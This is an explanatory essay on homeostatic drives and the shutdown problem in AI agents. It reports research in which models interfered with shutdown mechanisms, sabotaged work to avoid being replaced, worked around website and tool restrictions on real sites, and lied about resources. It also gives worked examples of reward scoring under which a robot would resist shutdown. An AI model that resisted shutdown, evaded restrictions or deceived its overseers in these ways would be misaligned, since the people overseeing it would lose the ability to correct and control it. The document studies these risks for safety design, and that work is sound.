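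An ordinary unfinished task can have a similar effect. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, despite explicit instructions not to. The rate depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Oddly, models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where operators normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

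Separate work at Google DeepMind shows how hard such results are to interpret. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models summarised a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing them, and sometimes sabotaged the work to protect themselves. Removing one sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. The researchers present such findings as a way to distinguish genuine misalignment from behaviour caused by the prompt.

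But an agent that wanted to survive would also behave better once the threat to its weights had gone, so the drop fits both explanations. Sabotage fell further when the researchers removed a description of the model as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment". This result is more telling because those words don't change what the model stands to lose. To test for self-preservation properly, the researchers could keep the threat and state it in the dullest language possible.

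### Working around a restriction

Most of these experiments put a model in a contrived situation. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases from the company's own evaluations and everyday internal use. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

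In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

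None of the four kinds of action is good evidence of hoarding or self-preservation, because Claude got data it could use for its task and nothing was threatening to end it. But Claude did evade several restrictions, and restrictions are one of the ways people control agents. An agent can therefore be hard to control without wanting to survive or accumulate anything, because it treats rules as obstacles to finishing its task. Anthropic published examples but no rate, so it is unclear how often this happens.

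In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in simulated scenarios that contained no harmful request. In one, an AI system is summarising patient records in an overwhelmed hospital while staff ask for the next summary. The risky response is to send the records to an outside service that could process them faster. Chen and colleagues tested 21 agents and concluded that risky choices are common, though the rates depended strongly on the character the agent had to play and on whether the scenario was presented as real.

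### What is left for drives to explain

Agents given tasks have controlled their environment, taken resources and interfered with shutdown, so none of these behaviours can count as a sign of a drive. Giving an agent a task instead of a drive doesn't reliably prevent them either. The comparison doesn't cover self-repair, because none of these studies damaged an agent and watched whether it recovered.

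A behaviour can be attributed to a drive only if changing the drive alone changes the behaviour. Some of the earlier experiments come close to this standard. A robot rewarded for avoiding surprise braced itself on a cliff, while a robot rewarded for novelty jumped off the same cliff. Simulated thirsty agents pressed the key for water less often as they approached their set point. The hiders, by contrast, kept locking boxes until they ran out of time or boxes. A homeostatic drive may therefore better explain why an agent stops collecting than why it starts.

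Drives also last longer than many tasks. The robot that fetches a part has no further reason to stay switched on after delivering it, whereas the need to recharge returns each time a battery drains. But some tasks have no end, and an agent told to keep earning money has as lasting a reason to stay in operation as one that gets hungry.

The evidence is weaker for language-model agents, because a need and a task usually both reach the model as text. When an agent in a simulated famine attacks its neighbour, the cause might be its falling energy or the same readiness to push through obstacles that Claude showed on government websites. Separating these two causes would take four groups of agents in the same world: one with only a need, one with only a task, one with both and one with neither.

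Suppose 5% of agents with neither a need nor a task stored resources, compared with 35% of those with only a need, 35% of those with only a task and 40% of those with both. Adding a need would raise the rate by 30 percentage points in agents without a task, but by only 5 in agents with one. Removing the need from an agent with a task would then change very little, even though a need alone was enough to cause storing.

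## Can an agent with drives be stopped or redirected?

A designer who turns a robot's need into a reward has to decide what value the reward will have after someone switches the robot off. That choice can determine whether the robot has a reason to resist shutdown.

### What being off is worth

Whether a robot has a reason to resist shutdown can depend on how its designer scores being off. Suppose a robot stays 2 units from its energy set point forever, its discount factor is 0.9, and its designer penalises it at each step by its distance from the set point. Staying on is then worth −2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20. If the program records nothing after shutdown, being off is worth 0, so the robot scores higher if it is shut down. If the designer instead treats a robot that is off as having an empty battery, 10 units from the set point, being off is worth −10 / (1 − 0.9) =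 −100, and the robot has a reason to resist shutdown.

The drive-reduction reward is positive when deviation falls, so a robot whose deviation never changes gets a reward of 0. Being off also gives 0 if the program records nothing. If being off counts as a deviation of 10, switching the robot off raises its deviation once, from 2 to 10, for a reward of -8.

| How the designer scores the off state | Penalty for deviation (running is worth −20) | Reward for reducing deviation (running is worth 0) |
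|---|---|---|
| Nothing recorded | 0: welcomes shutdown | 0: indifferent |
| Deviation stays at 2 | −20: indifferent | 0: indifferent |
| Deviation becomes 10 | −100: resists | −8: resists |
| Deviation becomes 0 | 0: welcomes shutdown | 2: welcomes shutdown |

The robot has just as much reason to prevent a loss of 8 under drive reduction as a loss of 80 under the penalty. Suppose disabling the switch adds one unit of deviation for one step. Under the penalty, the robot loses 1 to avoid losing 80. Under drive reduction, it loses 1 and gets 0.9 back a step later, so it gives up 0.1 to avoid losing 8. In both cases, the robot avoids a loss 80 times as large as the one it accepts.

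If switching a robot off holds its deviation at the last value, the robot is indifferent to being switched off only if that deviation was not about to change. A robot that is 2 units short and one step from its dock would lose a reward by being switched off, while one that is running down far from any dock would avoid further losses. Testing the switch on an idle robot therefore tells an operator little about how a robot low on charge would respond as it approaches its dock. The table also assumes that the robot plans well. A trained robot that has never encountered an off switch may not have learned to seek or avoid it.

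In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the default incentives to resist. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down safely when someone pressed a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent also had to pass this behaviour on to any new systems it built. None of the proposals they examined met all the requirements.

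One approach, *utility indifference*, adjusts the agent's score to cancel the difference between shutting down and continuing to run. In the example with penalties, the designer would add 80 to the robot's score at shutdown if off counts as a deviation of 10, or subtract 20 if the program records nothing. The right amount changes whenever the robot's prospects change. Even an exact adjustment doesn't give the robot a reason to keep the switch working, although Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists, among the conditions for a solution, that the agent should want to preserve the switch.

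*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general limit. No single reward for the agent to maximise can satisfy all five criteria from *Corrigibility* across every world where being off scores 0 forever and the agent can permanently replace its reward with a high constant. A designer could still find a reward that satisfies them for one robot in one building.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this avoids some of the dangers of instrumental convergence and provides a trip wire for dangerous capabilities. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off, but Goldstein and Robinson think designers can overcome this problem.

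A robot that is penalised for deviating from its set point, with nothing recorded after shutdown, would sometimes seek shutdown as an unintended effect of that scoring. Running at the set point and being off are both worth 0, so the robot would have a reason to provoke its operator into shutting it down only when it expected its battery to run low. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that agents never cause a shutdown request, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. That reason does not apply to a robot that seeks shutdown because of a low battery.

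An operator could check for these patterns by interrupting the same robot at many levels of need. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a similar method for language-model agents. It turns recorded runs of ordinary tasks into shutdown tests, since the runs already contain moments when an overseer could intervene.

### When an agent has a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes conditions under which a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide.

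Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows the action's value and stops it only when it is harmful, waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse when the person chooses rationally, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either helpful or harmful.

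The result depends on the person's judgement. If the person stopped half of all actions at random, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give its passenger an off switch.

Whether a robot lets a person switch it off also depends on whose interests it serves. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the robot in the off-switch game already aims at what is good for a person, and giving a robot that aim is itself an unsolved problem. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the person knows what the action is worth and the robot doesn't. A robot with a drive to keep its battery charged can read its own gauge, so it knows the action's value better than the person does and has no reason to defer to them.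 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the person's choice carries no information about the action's value, waiting for that choice is never better than the best of the robot's other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off.

A robot with drives can have a reason to obey a person who knows more than it does about its own needs. If the operator stops the robot only when a faulty dock would damage its battery, the robot can learn that obeying protects the battery. But this would not give it a reason to obey an order that benefits only the operator.

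### Changing, supplying or withholding the need

An operator who wants a robot to leave the dock free for others could lower its set point from 10 to 4. If the robot plans by its present set point, it evaluates a future at 4 as a permanent deviation of 6, which scores −60 under the penalty, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

The designer could always score the robot by its current set point, but changing the set point can then itself produce reward. A robot with a charge of 4 and a set point of 10 has a deviation of 6. Lowering its set point to 4 removes the deviation and immediately gives a drive-reduction agent a reward of 6. If the operator does this whenever a hungry robot blocks a doorway, the robot can get reward by blocking doorways instead of finding the dock.

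Ignoring the jump at the moment of change creates a different problem. If a fully charged robot's set point dropped from 10 to 4, the robot would lose nothing at the change and then earn a reward of 6, before discounting, as its battery drained. If the operator then restored the old set point, the robot could earn another 6 by recharging. Making the set point adjustable is therefore not enough, because the robot would gain from every reversal and have a reason to provoke more. *Corrigibility Transformation* sets out a general method for turning any goal into one that accepts updates, including for agents that know they exist.

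Supplying what an agent needs is less intrusive. A fully charged robot may stop competing for the dock. But it may stockpile charge if it expects deliveries to stop, and it has a reason to cause trouble if that brings deliveries sooner. With language-model agents, the operator may also be wrong about what the agent needs. In the Sugarscape experiment, GPT-4o agents kept exploring even when they had plenty of energy.

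Withholding what an agent needs gives it a reason to find another supplier, and may also make threats less effective. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a "survival bandit", an agent that repeatedly chooses between gambles and must stop when its budget reaches zero. The agent cannot lose more than it has, so with a budget of b, it counts any larger loss as b. Its *principal*, the person it works for, may have to bear the rest.

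In the main example, an AI assistant can give one of three answers. The budget is the user's remaining satisfaction, and the conversation ends if it runs out.

| Answer | Possible effects on satisfaction | Average for the user | Average for the assistant, budget 10, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
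| Extreme | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The user does best with the moderate answer, but the assistant chooses the extreme one because it counts the possible loss of 100 as a loss of 10. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would not change its choice. The principal could instead reward an outcome that the extreme answer never produces. Here, a bonus of more than 8 for the neutral outcome would make the assistant ask for more detail. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that such a bonus can always work if some action shares no outcomes with the harmful one, but they can't guarantee a solution otherwise.

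A small budget can make the assistant reckless, but when many rounds remain, it becomes more cautious than the user would like, because it would lose all its future rewards if the conversation ended. With a large budget, it chooses the answer that is best on average. Withholding resources is therefore most dangerous when an agent has little left and looks only a short way ahead.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on a coin game. Each model started with $1 and could take a sure $1 per round or flip a coin to win or lose $10. In a three-round game, the average final balance is about $6.88 after starting with the gamble and $6.50 after starting with the safe choice. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gambled when told to think as long as they needed, but played safe when told to answer quickly. All five models correctly played safe in a ten-round game,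 where the averages are $10 for the gamble and $11 for the safe choice.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these as illustrations rather than statistical results. The models were instructed to maximise their expected returns, so the game tests whether they notice limited liability, not whether they have a drive to survive. The game also suggests that a better reasoner can be worse for a principal. If someone else had to cover the $9 debt from losing the first flip, that flip alone would cost that person $4.50 on average.

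### Needs that can be satisfied

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued since 2017 that designers should give AI systems several needs that can each be fully met. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas contrasts such a system with one that makes as many paperclips as possible. A system with a target of 100 paperclips gains nothing from making the 101st, and if its other needs are also met, it can stop acting. Pihlakas expects it to be easier to interrupt too, because it gains less by continuing.

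If the designer combines needs by adding up squared deviations, an agent that is 10 units short of one need and 0 short of another gets a penalty of 100, while an agent that is 5 short of each gets a penalty of 50. The agent therefore can't make up for badly neglecting one need by perfectly satisfying another.

The main objection is that an agent whose need is met today can still want more certainty that it will be met tomorrow, and this desire for certainty has no set point. Suppose a robot is at its set point but has a 1% chance of ending up permanently 10 units away, which would be a loss of 100. The expected loss is 1. Reducing the chance to 0.1% is worth 0.9, and reducing it to 0.01% is worth another 0.09. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a guard on the dock, then a second dock, then control of the power station can each be worth having.

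A penalty for effort gives the robot a reason to stop. If each tenfold reduction in risk carries a penalty of 0.05, the robot makes the first two and skips the third, which would gain it only 0.009, for a net gain of 0.89. But a reader of Pihlakas's post pointed out that a lazy AI could copy itself without the laziness and let the copy build an impenetrable fortress around its paperclips. If making the copy also carries a penalty of 0.05 and the copy removes nearly all the risk, the robot's net gain is about 0.95, more than it gets by doing the work itself.

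Pihlakas replied that making a copy takes effort, that the original should be responsible for what its copy does, and that building a fortress would interfere with the agent's other needs. These are good design requirements, but they don't follow from homeostasis, so the designer has to make the agent count its copies' effort and side effects as its own. Pihlakas accepts that satiable needs are only one of several things a safe system requires.

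Another reply is to cap the certainty the agent wants, for example by counting a 99% chance of staying in range as complete success. A robot with a 99.5% chance would then gain nothing from building a fortress. It would accept an inspection that lowered its chance to 99.2%, but would have a reason to resist one that lowered it to 98%. The cap also gives the robot no reason to avoid excessive control if that is the easiest way to reach 99%.

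Designers could also make the agent care only about the near future, which would make long-term control less valuable to it. But the survival-bandit results suggest that a short horizon can lead a cautious agent with few resources to gamble. Limits on effort seem the most promising of these options, if they also cover work the agent delegates.

### Language models that start well and drift

A language model may not keep to a set point written into its prompt. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in four simple text simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model in each simulation. After every step, the model received the current levels, a separate reward for each objective and the full history of the run.

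| Scenario | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest steadily without depleting the stock | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One need | Keep one level near its target | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two needs | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both drove one level far above its target in some runs |
| Two growing totals | Divide up to 10 units per step between them | Both tended to put everything into one |

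Pihlakas and Kuriakose aimed to classify failures rather than rank models, and they published no overall failure rates. Some runs succeeded throughout, and many went well for tens of steps before they failed.

In one run with two needs, GPT-4o mini controlled both levels for about 40 steps. It then kept consuming for the second need although that level was already too high, and finished 227 units above the target. In another run, it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with few interruptions until it was consuming 325 at a time. The second need finished 10,978 units above its target of 100, while the first was only 3 units off.

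The rewards don't explain this. The simulation gave the model 1 point for each unit consumed, an odd choice for a test of homeostasis, but it deducted 10 points for each unit of deviation outside a tolerated range. In one step near the end of the worst run, the model gained 320 points for consuming 320 units but lost more than 106,000.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes for the drift, including a default towards maximising and a tendency of models to imitate their own earlier outputs. Imitation fits the worst run well, because the sequence 310, 315, 320, 325 is easy to continue. It also fits GPT-4o mini's behaviour in the harvesting task, where the model repeated the sequence 2, 3, 4 although it could have taken 5 units at every step without reducing a full stock. A direct test would hide the model's past actions but show it the current levels, which are enough to do the task.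 If the drift stopped, imitation would be the likely cause.

Even if the models had no drive to get more of anything, an operator would face the same practical problem, because a 30-step test would have passed a run that failed after 40 steps. Both models are small and old by late 2026, so the results can't be used to estimate how often current models would drift.

### Sharing another's need

If an agent's drive included someone else's need, the agent would have a reason to look after that person. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) tested this idea with two simulated agents. The "possessor" could eat food or pass it to the "partner", which depended on what it received. At each step, an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low energy. A run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps.

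Possessors that pursued only their own need rarely shared. Letting them observe the partner's energy made little difference. They learned to share when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to their own:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

With this coupling alone, agents that had food gave it away indiscriminately because they couldn't tell when their partner was hungry. Agents that could also see their partner's energy gave food more selectively. The same pattern appeared when the agent with food had to carry it along a corridor, and when both agents could move around a field.

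The partner's death also ended the run for the possessor, but the uncoupled possessors, which were rewarded only for reducing their own drives, didn't learn to prevent it. They had little reward to lose when the run ended. This fits the case in which the program records nothing after shutdown.

The follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, hid the partner's energy behind an expression. The possessor learned to read it by practising on its own expression, since the same fixed function produced both. In the corridor, runs lasted about 350 steps on average when the possessor only observed the partner, and about 2,150 when its drive was coupled to what it inferred. With both observation and coupling, they lasted up to about 2,800. Observation alone hardly helped, since a partner that starts at its set point and receives no food lasts 333 steps.

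Coupling an agent to a person would be harder, because people differ from robots and can hide what they feel. In the experiment, the partner's expression always reflected its energy, but an agent rewarded for a person's apparent comfort might learn to make the person smile without meeting their needs.

Coupling can also bring back resistance to shutdown. Suppose a robot's own need gives it no preference between being on and off, but it expects its partner to stay 10 units from the set point without its help. If it counts half of that future deviation, shutdown is worth −50 to it. The robot then has a reason to avoid being stopped because it is useful to its partner, much like the robot that disabled its destroy button to preserve people's power.

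### Survival pressure as a way to align agents

Masumori and Ikegami propose relying on agents' need to survive instead of trying to limit it. They argue that developers must keep revising rules and training as society changes, whereas agents that depend on society for resources would adapt on their own. They did not test this proposal, but their experiments and later ones produced relevant results.

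Selecting models by survival in the famine test would have favoured GPT-4o, which usually attacked, over Claude 3.5 Haiku, which usually shared. The test had no society to reward good behaviour, so it isn't a fair test of the whole proposal. Emergence World did have laws, votes and payments, yet every agent survived in both the town with the most crime and the town with the least, and some agents in the latter lied about being out of credits. Survival pressure favours any behaviour that brings in resources, including deceiving the people or agents who hand them out.

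Human societies deal with deception by checking claims and punishing fraud. Similar institutions might work for AI agents, but the checks would have to cover ordinary conduct, because Avida's organisms evolved to behave differently in a test that decided whether they survived. In the survival-bandit model, an agent has the least to lose from punishment when its reserves are nearly gone and it has little future to protect. Punishment would therefore most reliably deter agents that have comfortable reserves and expect to continue for a long time, which are also the agents under the least pressure to survive.

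A better experiment would let agents earn energy from people for useful work, and vary whether the agents could also steal energy and whether people checked the work. If the proposal is right, helpful behaviour would spread and persist. If it persisted only where theft was impossible and the checks were reliable, the safeguards would be the main reason it persisted.

The proposal also conflicts with the aim of building agents that accept being switched off. If agents are to behave well to avoid losing their resources, they must treat running out as a loss, like the robot whose off state counts as a deviation of 10. Avoiding that loss gives the robot a reason both to serve the people who keep it running and to stop them from switching it off.
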